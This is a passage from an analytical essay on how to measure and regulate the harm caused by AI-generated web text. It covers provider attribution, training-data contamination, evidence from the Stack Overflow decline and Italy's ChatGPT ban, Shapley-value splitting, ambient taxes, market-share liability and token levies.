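| Identical | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The damage can be split simply, with half assigned to each provider, only if their errors are unrelated. If the errors are identical, the two providers would cause 1 unit of damage each on their own but 4 together. Removing either provider's text would then avoid 3 units, so assigning each provider the damage its removal would avoid gives a total of 6 units for 4 units of harm. If the errors are opposite, they cancel out, and removing either provider's text would make the new model worse.

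Real providers probably fall between the first two rows. Their models learn from much of the same text and sometimes from each other's output, so they are likely to share some errors. A regulator could still choose a rule for splitting the joint damage, such as in proportion to each provider's volume of text, but the measurements alone could not show which rule is fair.

A direct experiment would train a small model on a large sample of web text, then train the same model again several times from scratch, each time leaving out the pages attributed to one provider. Researchers could then compare the models on human writing, especially about rare subjects. To detect errors that only show up in combination, they would also have to leave out pairs of providers. With five providers, leaving out each one and each pair would take 15 training runs beyond the first, and more to average out chance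 differences between runs.

Attribution errors would distort the results. If the attribution method mistook Kimi's pages for Claude's, the version without Anthropic's text would also lack much of Moonshot's. The results would also apply only to the training method used. The same pages might do almost no damage to a model whose developer had a better filter, so a provider's measured harm could fall even if the provider's behaviour stayed the same.

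### Filtering and deliberate use

Developers can choose which web text to train on. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading companies hold large collections of text from before AI text became common, and that their methods of selecting good training text have improved. Each new model can therefore be trained on a mix of old human text and filtered new pages.

Even an imperfect filter could make a large difference. Suppose 25% of a collection is AI text, and a filter removes 80% of it along with 5% of the human text. The AI share falls to 6.6%. Under the formula for a fixed mismatch, the extra error falls by a factor of about 14, because it is proportional to the square of the AI share. The gain would be smaller if the AI text that gets past the filter were the most harmful to train on.

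Filtering AI text out of training data can also remove human text. A filter that removes 5% of human text on average might remove far more of an unusual kind, such as legal notices or writing in a minority dialect. The next model would then lose rare content that the filter was meant to protect.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that screens whole collections of text before training. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much each text's predictability varies across three small language models. The tool combines these measurements into a single distance between the collection and a reference sample of human text written before AI text was widespread. Screening whole collections helps because errors on individual documents partly average out.

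A simple cutoff flagged about four times as many clean collections as intended, so Myakala and colleagues had to calibrate it more carefully for each type of writing to bring the rate close to its target. In a small training test, the AI text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so they couldn't show that removing it helps. They found signs that removing too much text is risky. The score doesn't identify which model wrote the text, so it can't be used to measure each provider's share of the contamination.

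Xie and Hu list watermarks as another way to filter AI text out of training data. A provider can test web pages for its own watermark, but it would need access to rivals' detectors to recognise their text. This gives developers a practical reason to share detectors, even without a quota.

Developers also train on AI text deliberately. Wu and colleagues describe it as central to developing language models, including models that improve by learning from their own output. Distillation is another example, and medical researchers use artificial patient records when privacy rules prevent them from using real ones. In these cases the developer knows where the text came from and can choose what to include.

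Selecting which outputs to train on can completely change the result. If a model attempts 1,000 arithmetic problems and a program keeps only the correct solutions, the next model learns from better examples than the first model typically produces. The program adds information that the first model didn't have. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even minimal feedback of this kind greatly reduced the risk of collapse. People apply a weaker check to web pages when they publish only the drafts they like, although a shop owner may choose a page for its sales appeal rather than its accuracy.

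### Better models on a more polluted web

Models have continued to improve as AI text has spread to about a quarter of the longer pages in Common Crawl. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-4o in Desai and colleagues' detection test. This is strong evidence against the prediction that AI text on the web would soon make new models useless, at least at present levels of AI text and with developers' present methods.

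Newer models' better scores are weak evidence that AI text does no harm, because much else changed at the same time. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion, with far more computing power. Suppose an old model gets 20% of a test's questions wrong and its successor gets 10% wrong, but the successor would have got only 9% wrong without AI text in its training data. AI text has then made the new model worse than it could have been, even though it is much better than the old one. Published scores would include the 20% and the 10%, but not the 9% needed to measure the harm.

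Average scores can also miss the losses that researchers consider most likely. A model might score higher on exams than its predecessor but give less accurate answers about a small town's history or a rarely written language. Detecting this would require many questions on rare subjects, and those questions would have to stay in use for years without leaking into the training data.

The record is also short, since ChatGPT is less than five years old and only a few generations of models have trained on a web with much AI text. Filtering may also have removed most of that text before training. In that case, models have improved more because developers spent money on good filters than because the pages are harmless.

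A better test would train two identical models, one on text from a 2021 crawl and the other on the same amount of text from a 2026 crawl, and compare them on human writing about subjects that have changed little. Other changes to the web, such as a different mix of shops, news and blogs, would still affect the result. Researchers could reduce their effect by matching the pages on subject and type. They could then remove the suspected AI pages from the 2026 sample to see how much of the difference disappeared.

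## What the web would look like without a given system

A crawl from 2021 records what the web contained before AI text spread, but not what it would contain today if nobody had built language models, or if only one of today's systems were missing. Any of these three versions of the web could serve as the counterfactual baseline, and the estimate of AI's damage depends heavily on which one an analyst compares with today's web.

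Suppose a country's websites now publish 1,000 useless pages about garden hoses a month. Some come from language models and some don't.

| Baseline | Useless pages a month | Difference from today's 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The web before 2022 | 400 | 600 |
| Today's web without any AI writing tools | 550 | 450 |
| Today's web without system A | 960 | 40 |

The first comparison counts everything that has changed since 2022 as an effect of AI, including the growth of online shops. The second leaves out 150 pages that publishers would have added anyway, using cheap writers or older software. In the third, most of A's customers move to a rival, so the web has only 40 fewer pages. That figure can change even if A's customers stay the same. If a new competitor launches next year and more of them would switch, A's contribution might fall from 40 pages to 10.

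A legislator deciding whether to restrain the whole industry needs to compare today's web with a web without any AI systems. Anyone who wants to know what switching off one system would achieve needs to compare it with a web where only that system is missing. Most studies of AI text on the web use the web before 2022 as their baseline, because it is the only one of the three that anyone has observed.

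### What AI text replaced

People were filling the web with junk long before ChatGPT. Content farms paid freelancers small sums for articles on whatever people were searching for, and in 2011 Google changed its rankings to demote these sites. Spammers used software that copied articles and replaced some words with synonyms. A plumbing firm could produce pages for 300 towns by changing the town's name in a template. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* calls such material "filler text" because its exact content doesn't matter as long as it attracts attention. The paper describes language models as a new way to produce it.

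*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found that web content is often translated into many languages, so poorly that machines probably did it. In languages with little material online, these translations make up a large fraction of all web text. Much of it seems to come from low-quality English pages translated in bulk. If the owner of such a site now redoes the translations with a language model, the count of AI text rises, but the new version may well read better than the old one.

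The web had almost no AI text in 2019. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it made up between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how well connected a site was, and even that may be leftover detector error. There seems to be no comparable data over time for all kinds of junk, so it is unclear how much older junk AI text replaced. Dolezal and colleagues' null result on false claims would make sense if AI text had mostly replaced text that was no more accurate, but that result is weak evidence.

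The next example groups 100 AI pages by what would have existed without the system. Each AI page or older junk page wastes three minutes of readers' time, while each useful human page saves them ten minutes.

| What would have existed instead | AI pages | Extra minutes lost per page | Total minutes lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An equally bad page | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No page | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| A useful human page | 10 | 13 | 130 |
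| Total | 100 | | 220 |

Without a baseline, the damage would be 300 minutes. Subtracting what would have happened anyway lowers it to 220 minutes, more than half of which comes from the ten pages that displaced human writing. If AI had displaced 20 useful pages and only 50 bad ones, the damage would be 350 minutes, which is more than the 300 minutes that the AI pages themselves waste.

An AI system can also reduce the amount of human writing on the web without adding pages of its own. When a programmer asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it on a forum, the web loses a public question and its answers. Detectors and watermarks can't reveal this loss because there is no AI text to test.

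### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared it with four similar sites where ChatGPT was a poor substitute. Two were its Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The others covered mathematics, which early versions of ChatGPT did badly. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts changes that affected all the sites:

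effect of ChatGPT = change on Stack Overflow − change on the comparison sites

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the comparison sites, they fell by 15% on average over that period and by about 25% by the end. Given the standard error, the average fall could be between about 5% and 24%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. They did not extend the comparison beyond mid-2023 because by then other models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics.

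The 25% is a lower bound only if no other event at the time affected Stack Overflow alone. But the site banned AI-generated answers five days after ChatGPT's release, and *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) notes that the ban may have affected participation on its own.

Stack Overflow was also already shrinking. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline in questions to about 2014, when moderators began closing more of them. Weekly posts fell from roughly 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. If that trend had continued, they would have fallen to between 46,000 and 49,000 by May 2024, but they fell to 30,000. The earlier trend could therefore explain between a third and a half of the drop over those two years. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), which reports a 76.5% drop in new questions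 between November 2022 and December 2024, reasonably calls AI an accelerant rather than the sole cause.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found a different pattern on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. Their paper, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities with 90 hobby communities, where people mostly post projects and photos. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

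Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and often found differences as large as the published estimates for ChatGPT. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, for example, fell by 18.3% after the launch, but had already been falling by about 18% a year. They argue that earlier studies could have mistaken such drift for an effect of AI, and that none of them used a comparison group from the same months that AI can't easily replace. That seems unfair to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who chose their four comparison sites because AI couldn't easily replace them, and who got similar results after allowing for each site's earlier trend. Still, drift is a serious worry with only five sites.

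Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found a fall of roughly 20% on Stack Overflow within 15 weeks but none in Reddit's communities for software developers, so the subject of the questions doesn't explain why the two platforms differ. The researchers suggest that people go to Reddit partly for company, which a chatbot replaces less well than it replaces answers.

The harm depends partly on which kinds of questions disappeared. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had a model rate the difficulty of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The later shares are of a much smaller total. If the same shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,300 in November 2022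 to at most 13,800 in December 2024. Most of the loss would then have been in easier questions, and people may have found answers to many of those elsewhere.

A count of posts can also miss a loss of human writing if AI wrote some of the remaining posts. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied answers on 170 related sites, many of which had rules against AI text. Use of words that models favour rose about 14% above its earlier trend, while none of 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words rose more than about 7%. Relative to comparison words, the rise was 29% on the sites where people edited their answers least and zero where they edited most. Liu could not observe who used a model, so editing habits may only indicate which communities adopted AI.

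### Italy's ban

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and allowed it back about four weeks later. The ban was sudden and unrelated to what Italians were writing, which makes it a natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) both used it to compare Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with programmers in nearby countries.

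| | Bonabi and colleagues | Kreitmeir and Raschky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison countries | France and Portugal | Austria, France and Spain |
| Users | 88,022 | Over 36,000 |
| Period | 8 weeks before the ban, 4 during, 4 after | 4 working days before and 4 after it began |
| Output of all users | Down 6.4% | No significant change |
| Output of less experienced users | Down 15.2% | Up 8% to 9% |

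The two studies disagree even about the direction of the effect on beginners. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days is too short a period, but their estimate for the first week of the ban already shows a fall of about 8%. The different measures may matter more, since Bonabi and colleagues counted actions such as adding code, while Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a user did anything productive on a given day.

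Bonabi and colleagues also report that access to ChatGPT raised knowledge sharing, such as comments on other people's code, by 9.6%. But that figure compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had access in both periods. Knowledge sharing showed no significant change during the ban. A burst of postponed activity could explain the 9.6% rise just as well as a benefit from ChatGPT could.

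These studies also disagree about whether Italians could use a rival chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, whereas Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, the effects of the ban are closer to those of losing all chatbots than to those of losing one among many. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in attempts to get around the ban, so neither study measures a complete loss of access.

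Another study of the ban, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value relative to less exposed ones.

None of this measures text on web pages, and the ban probably came too early to have a detectable effect there. The AI share of all pages grew by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a month over the next two years. Even if the ban had stopped that growth in Italy, one month's difference would be too small for current detectors to find.

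### Outages as experiments

A service outage removes one system for a few hours while its rivals keep running. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses ChatGPT's outages to study how relying on it affects students' learning. The researchers compare students by how many seconds of outage occurred while they worked on a question. Outages don't depend on a student's ability, so they help separate the effect of ChatGPT from differences between users and non-users.

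Financial researchers also use outages to study the effects of AI systems. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. A 2026 study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic comes closest to comparing providers, covering outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes that study as a test of how stocks react to news with and without these services.

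An outage at one provider lets researchers calculate that provider's short-run marginal contribution without attributing individual pages to it, which no detector can do. Suppose websites normally publish 10,000 AI pages an hour, and the total falls to 9,500 while provider A is down. A's contribution is the missing 500 pages an hour.

A trader who misses a news item can't trade on it the next day, but a shop owner can still publish a garden-hose page a day late. If 450 of the 500 pages missing during an outage appear within a week, the lasting effect is only 50 pages. An outage can also overstate the effect of removing a system permanently, because customers have little time to find a rival system. Some companies' software may switch to another model automatically, which would leave no gap to measure.

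Product launches and price cuts could provide longer-lasting changes to study. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) examines reviews around several such dates. After a price cut on 1 March 2023, average ratings and the share of five-star reviews changed significantly, but the researchers found few effects on the number of reviews when they looked at each date separately. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studies how demand for existing models changes when a rival releases a new one. This can help show how replaceable a model is, by distinguishing customers taken from other models from new use. The method assumes that nothing else important happened at the same time and that the release didn't draw customers to or from the service that supplied the data.

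### When either provider would do

Suppose a spammer wants 100 pages and could get them equally well from either of two providers. If one disappears, the other supplies all 100. Each provider's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though the web would have 100 fewer spam pages if neither existed.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total in 1953. Imagine that the providers arrive one at a time, and record how much damage each adds on arrival. A provider's Shapley value is its average over every possible order:

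| Order of arrival | Pages added by A | Pages added by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 100 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The shares now add up to 100. In the earlier example of five identical systems, this method would assign each 120,000 of the 600,000 wasted minutes.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, and contributors with identical effects must get equal shares. A contributor that adds nothing to any combination must get zero. When two kinds of damage are added together, each contributor's share of the combined damage must equal its share of the first plus its share of the second.

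Under these seemingly fair conditions, the method assigns 50 pages each to A and B even if A wrote all 100, because it considers what each could have supplied. B would reasonably object to being held responsible for pages it didn't write. Dividing the damage in proportion to actual output would avoid this objection, but would ignore how easily each provider's customers could have gone elsewhere.

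The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor.

| Contributors | A's share | B's share | Others' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 50 | 50 | |
| A, B and an equally good open-weight model | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Two of A's systems and one of B's | 66.7 | 33.3 | |
| A, B and the spammer | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

In the third row, A's share rises only because the regulator counts its two systems separately. In the last row, no pages appear without the spammer, so a provider adds damage only if it arrives after the spammer and before its rival, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Most people would probably want the spammer to carry some responsibility, but the formula doesn't determine which parties to include.

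It also requires far more information than anyone has. With 20 systems there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, counting the one with no systems, and the calculation requires the damage for each. Researchers can observe today's combination and perhaps a few others during outages. They would have to estimate the rest using a model of customers' behaviour.

### Harm that no contributor makes worse

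Derek Parfit discusses a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, but both clearly act wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The group that causes the harm is the smallest one whose members would have prevented it by all acting differently. For the 100 spam pages, that group is A and B together.

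Parfit also imagines a thousand torturers, each pressing a button that increases every victim's pain by too little to notice. Adding one more garden-hose page to a million others is similar.

Shelly Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the effects of single acts can explain these cases without appeal to groups. If a million pages make searching worse, at least one of them must have made a difference. Suppose a volunteer moderator quits after every 1,000 junk pages, and each departure wastes 3,000 minutes of readers' time. A publisher who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding the page that makes a moderator quit. The expected harm is therefore three minutes, the same as the average harm per page.

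Julia Nefsky (2011) disagrees with Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. "Hard to search" is a vague description, like "bald", and there may be no particular page at which it becomes true. Kagan's best reply is that a reader who was asked after each new page whether searching had become worse would have to change their answer at some point. Nefsky responds that a reader who has to draw a line somewhere can change their answer even if their experience hasn't changed. In later work, she argues that an act can help bring about a harm without making a difference to it, as long as the harm might have failed to occur because too few people acted that way.

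Kagan's calculation works well for small contributions, but it doesn't solve the problem of replaceability. If B would certainly supply any page that A refuses, A's expected effect is still zero. If B has a 90% chance of supplying each page, A's expected effect is ten pages.

People who care only about the difference each act makes can reply that restricting A alone would burden its customers without reducing the spam readers see. The best answer from Parfit's side is that the same argument applies to B. If a regulator accepts it for both, readers get 100 spam pages that a rule covering both providers would have prevented. This answer works only if the regulator can restrict both. If B is an open-weight model, a limit on A may leave all 100 pages in place.

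## Whether the measurements can support a limit on each system

If customers can move freely between providers, a limit would probably have to cover all providers at once. For each provider, a regulator would need a unit, such as pages or minutes of readers' wasted time, and a count that outsiders could audit. The regulator would also need to know how large the error in that count might be, and which company is responsible for a page that several companies handled. The limit would have to be set at a level where exceeding it does more harm than the restriction itself.

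That last requirement is hard to meet even in theory. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model a market in which AI makes text cheaper to produce but harder to search through. More AI text always makes society better off when they set readers' sensitivity to clutter at 0.5, but makes it sharply worse off at 2.5 or above. Nobody knows which setting is closer to real readers. In their earlier paper, they consider tradable permits, which let polluters buy and sell parts of a fixed total. They warn that the "upper limit" on information pollution is difficult to define, and that a badly defined one could strengthen the largest platforms.

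### A quota as a constraint

In machine learning, a constrained decision process describes an agent that tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate cost below a limit:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

For a language model, the reward could be how well its replies serve users, and d would be the quota, such as 30,000 minutes of readers' time a month. Developers can train the model to stay within the quota by subtracting a multiple of the readers' time it uses from the reward, and raising the multiple whenever the total time exceeds d. The method works well for effects that appear immediately, such as the length of a reply.

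Any harm from a garden-hose page comes long after the model writes it. At the time of writing, the shop owner hasn't decided whether to publish the page, and nobody has read it. The best available substitute for measuring the harm is an average. If customers publish one draft in 50 and each published page wastes three minutes, the average draft wastes 3.6 seconds. A model trained on that average would treat all 50 drafts as slightly harmful, though 49 waste nobody's time. Some requests contain more evidence of likely harm, such as one for the same page with 300 different town names, and a developer could assign those a higher estimate.

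The cost also depends on what other systems' customers publish. In Zhang and Zhang's newer model, each reader's loss is:

loss = β × ln(1 + η × volume of AI text)

Here β is the reader's sensitivity to clutter and η sets the scale. If both are 1, raising the volume from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the harm to each reader, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10. The same text therefore does about a quarter as much harm when rivals have already published a large volume. The shape of this curve is an assumption, and damage to later models' training could instead grow with the square of the AI share, so that each extra page does more harm than the last. In both cases, a model could exceed its quota, or return to compliance, without any change in its own behaviour.

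A provider is better placed than its model to respond, because it can wait for the monthly figures and then raise prices for bulk customers or limit near-identical requests. But it would need reliable figures for its own share of the damage.

### An error budget for one provider

The next table shows the error in each estimate for the invented provider from the start, whose 50,000 pages a month waste 30,000 minutes that would not otherwise have been wasted. It gives each error as a factor. A factor of 1.5 means that, with 95% confidence, the true value lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5.

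| | Estimate | Sampling error | Systematic error | Main cause of the systematic error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of new pages with AI text | 25% | 1.03 | 1.3 | AI text that detectors miss |
| Provider's share of that text | 20% | 1.08 | 1.5 | Models with similar styles |
| Minutes wasted per page | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | Test readers who behave unlike real ones |
| Part that would not have happened anyway | 20% | 1.3 | 2.5 | Outages that differ from permanent removal |
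| Combined | 30,000 minutes | 1.4 | 3.5 | |

The first two sampling errors are those of a random sample of 10,000 pages. The systematic error of 1.3 is about the ratio between the two estimates of Open Pangram's sensitivity to English text, 93% and 72.5%. The error of 1.5 matches the attribution example, in which a rival's new release made provider A's share look almost 50% too high. No study has measured harm or baseline for a single provider's web pages, so those figures are guesses and may be optimistic.

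Because the estimates multiply, their errors combine through logarithms. If the errors are independent:

ln(combined factor) = √(sum of the squared logarithms of the separate factors)

Sampling and systematic errors together make the estimate of the provider's damage uncertain by a factor of 3.6 in either direction, so the damage lies between about 8,000 and 109,000 minutes. Collecting 100 times as much data of every kind would cut the sampling errors to about a tenth, but the factor would fall only to 3.5. A perfect record of which pages the provider wrote would still leave a factor of 3.3.

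An auditor could reduce some systematic errors by publishing pages of known origin and checking how many of them the count includes. This would improve the first two estimates but not the baseline.

### The margin a compliant provider needs

Suppose the limit is 30,000 minutes and the provider causes exactly that much damage. If the regulator fined every provider whose measured total exceeded the limit, this provider would have an even chance of being fined. Averaging over a year would barely help, because most of the error is systematic and would recur every month. To be reasonably safe from a fine, the provider would have to keep its true damage to about 8,000 minutes, little more than a quarter of the limit.

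The regulator could instead fine only providers whose measured total exceeds the limit by a wide margin. The margin in the table gives a provider exactly at the limit a 2.5% chance of being wrongly fined, assuming the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve.

| | Limit on pages | Limit on minutes wasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured total that triggers a fine | 1.6 times the limit | 3.6 times the limit |
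| Chance of catching a provider at twice the limit | 79% | 18% |
| Chance of catching a provider at five times the limit | Nearly 100% | 69% |

If 20 providers were at the limit and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful fine would still be 40%. Reducing each provider's risk to one in 1,000 would require raising the trigger for wasted minutes to about 7.6 times the limit.

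A limit on pages could therefore catch large violations if the auditor can measure a provider's share as well as the table assumes, but it would count a useful manual the same as a page of junk. A limit on harm would distinguish the two but would miss most providers that caused twice the permitted damage.

Limiting each provider's change from year to year would cancel some of the measurement error. If an auditor's estimate for a provider is 50% too high in both years, a 20% cut still shows up as 20%. But each new model can change the error, and the providers that polluted most in the first year would get the largest allowances.

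### Charging every provider for the total

Regulators of farm pollution face much the same problem. Rain washes fertiliser from many fields into one river, and an inspector can measure the river but not each farm's contribution. The agricultural economist Karp explains that ordinary pollution taxes can't work when regulators can't measure individual emissions. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed basing every farm's payment on the pollution in the river, and a journal published her article of the same name in 1988. Economists call this an ambient tax:

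payment = t × (measured pollution − target) + k if pollution exceeds the target

The tax rate is t, and k is a fixed penalty that applies only above the target. Below the target, the first part is negative and the polluter receives money. A regulator can use either part or both.

Suppose the pages of five equal providers together waste 750,000 minutes a month, the target is 600,000, t is 10 cents a minute and k is zero. Each provider pays $15,000. If one of them prevents 50,000 wasted minutes, its own bill falls by $5,000, which is the full value of the harm avoided. If the regulator instead split a single $15,000 bill five ways, that provider would save only $1,000 and might leave the effort to its rivals. Segerson avoids this free-riding by letting total payments exceed the total damage. But if waste fell below the target, to 550,000 minutes, the regulator would owe the five providers a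 total of $25,000 for an improvement worth $5,000. A fixed penalty alone avoids such payouts but can't reward a provider that does more than its share.

With an ambient tax, the regulator would not need to work out which model wrote each page. The tax could also work without a detector if researchers measured how long ordinary searches take. Providers would then pay nothing for useful AI text, whereas a tax based on AI prevalence would charge them for all of it. But the regulator would still have to put a price on the harm. Segerson adds that the regulator would also need to know what reductions cost each polluter and how they affect total pollution.

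She also accepts that polluters would sometimes be taxed for the effects of bad weather. For AI providers, the equivalent would be human content farms, changes to search rankings, and text from open-weight models whose users aren't taxed. An outsider could flood the web with text, and the listed providers would have to pay for it. A start-up would owe as much as the market leader unless the regulator set different terms for it, and Segerson warns that different terms might count as unlawful discrimination in taxation.

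The tax also doesn't fully solve the problem of replaceable providers. Refusing to write a spam page saves A the whole tax on that page if B refuses too, but saves nothing if B writes it instead. The same tax could therefore leave both providers writing spam or both refusing it, depending on what each expects the other to do. An agreement to refuse would resolve this, but the providers might then also block text that readers want, because in the example five providers acting together would save $25,000 by preventing $5,000 of harm.

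### Liability by market share

Courts have sometimes divided responsibility without knowing who caused a particular injury. Judith Sindell alleged that she developed a tumour because her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't identify the one that made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would owe a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

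Suppose a court applied this rule to three providers whose models wrote 40%, 24% and 16% of a country's AI text, and put the damage at $1 million. The providers would owe $400,000, $240,000 and $160,000. The remaining $200,000 is for text from open-weight models and other text that no provider accounts for. The dissenting judge in Sindell's case expected the companies that California courts could reach to end up paying the absent companies' shares too.

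The court would need to know the total harm and each provider's share, but it would not need a baseline. Providers would argue for whichever definition of the market gave them the smallest share. Gemini, for example, has a much larger share of chatbot visits than of AI text in Pangram's figures. A provider could also try to avoid liability by showing that a page has no watermark from its models, though editing might have removed the watermark.

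Two of the court's conditions fit AI text badly. All the companies made DES from the same formula, so sales were a reasonable guide to the risk each had created. But a page from one model may be much more useful than a page from another, and a charge based on market share would treat them alike. The majority also reasoned that negligent companies should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim. A provider whose model accurately answers a question about garden hoses has not obviously been negligent, and a reader is unlikely to sue over the loss of three minutes.

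### Charges on output volume

A charge on volume needs the least measurement. An opinion piece in The American Prospect notes that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. RightsTech's *Taxing the Slop* recommends a levy on the volume of output because it avoids deciding which content is bad. But volume can overstate how much AI content people consume. The same article cites a report by the music service Deezer that AI tracks made up 44% of uploads but less than 3% of streams.

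Segerson objects to taxing soil loss for a similar reason, since the fields that lose the most soil don't necessarily pollute the river most. The earlier chain from tokens to pages shows how large this mismatch could be for text. In its middle case, a provider generates 10 trillion tokens a month and 20 million pages end up online, or one page for every 500,000 tokens. If each page does 10 cents of harm, a charge of 20 cents per million tokens raises $2 million, which equals the total harm. But a content farm that generates 10,000 pages of 800 tokens each does $1,000 of harm and pays $1.60. Programmers, students and office workers who publish nothing pay almost all the rest. Charging the farm for its full harm would take a rate 625 times as high, which would make most harmless uses far more expensive.

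A tax rate that rose with each customer's volume would target content farms better, but a farm could split its work across many accounts. Providers could also lower the tax by redesigning their tokens so that each covers more text. Taxing the tokens' value instead of their number would prevent that, but would favour the cheap models that content farms probably prefer.

No legislature appears to have enacted a quota, tax or cap on AI-generated text. The closest bill in the US Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which three representatives introduced on 6 August and the House referred to two committees. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would rise with unemployment, because the bill's purpose is to pay for jobs. *Casar Leads Introduction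 of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, says that a company deploying an open-weight model would pay if it used the model to cut workforce costs, so a one-person content farm that never had employees might owe nothing.

Other proposals also aim at something other than a limit on each system. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) aims to make AI more efficient, although its title suggests a cap on pollution. RightsTech describes the technologist Mike Pepi's proposal for a "slop tax", a very small levy on the largest AI companies to support artists, researchers and cultural institutions. Such a levy could do some good and still be too small to discourage junk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax set below the true harm leaves part of that harm unpriced, but that the revenue could strengthen regulators. Here, the revenue could pay for a regular census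 of AI text.

### Duties on publishers and search engines

Publishers know which pages went online and search companies know which ones people saw, information that model providers lack. A search engine can also reduce harm without identifying who wrote each page. If half the pages about garden hoses are junk and the engine shows every page equally often, half of what readers see is junk. Showing each junk page a tenth as often as each good one cuts that share to about 9%.

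Measuring how much of what readers see is junk requires the search engine's traffic data and a judgement of quality, which even professional editors struggle to agree on. A narrower duty to demote near-copies would be easier to audit, though publishers could use language models to make each copy look different. A company whose search engine earns advertising money from junk would have a reason to grade it leniently, so an auditor should run its own searches and have independent readers grade the results.

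A duty to demote low-quality pages would not affect a nurse's well-made AI translation, but a duty to demote pages made with AI would. Either duty could hide good pages by mistake. Zhang and Zhang warn that rules against information pollution may lead to censorship or uneven enforcement, and a small site would have little chance to contest its ranking.

Duties on publishers work best where an editor can question the author. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel of journal editors agreed that human authors remain accountable for their work and should disclose substantial help from AI, but disagreed about how detailed the disclosure should be. Compliance may be poor outside journals, since newspapers have rarely disclosed their use of AI. A regulator could more easily hold publishers responsible for false claims, no matter how they wrote the page, but that would not address accurate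 pages that only repeat others.

### Certifying human writing instead

Dolezal and colleagues doubt that detectors and removable watermarks will be enough, and suggest verifying that text came from a person. They mention standards like C2PA, which attaches a signed record of origin to a file. They also want search engines to favour verified human writing and a wider range of ideas.

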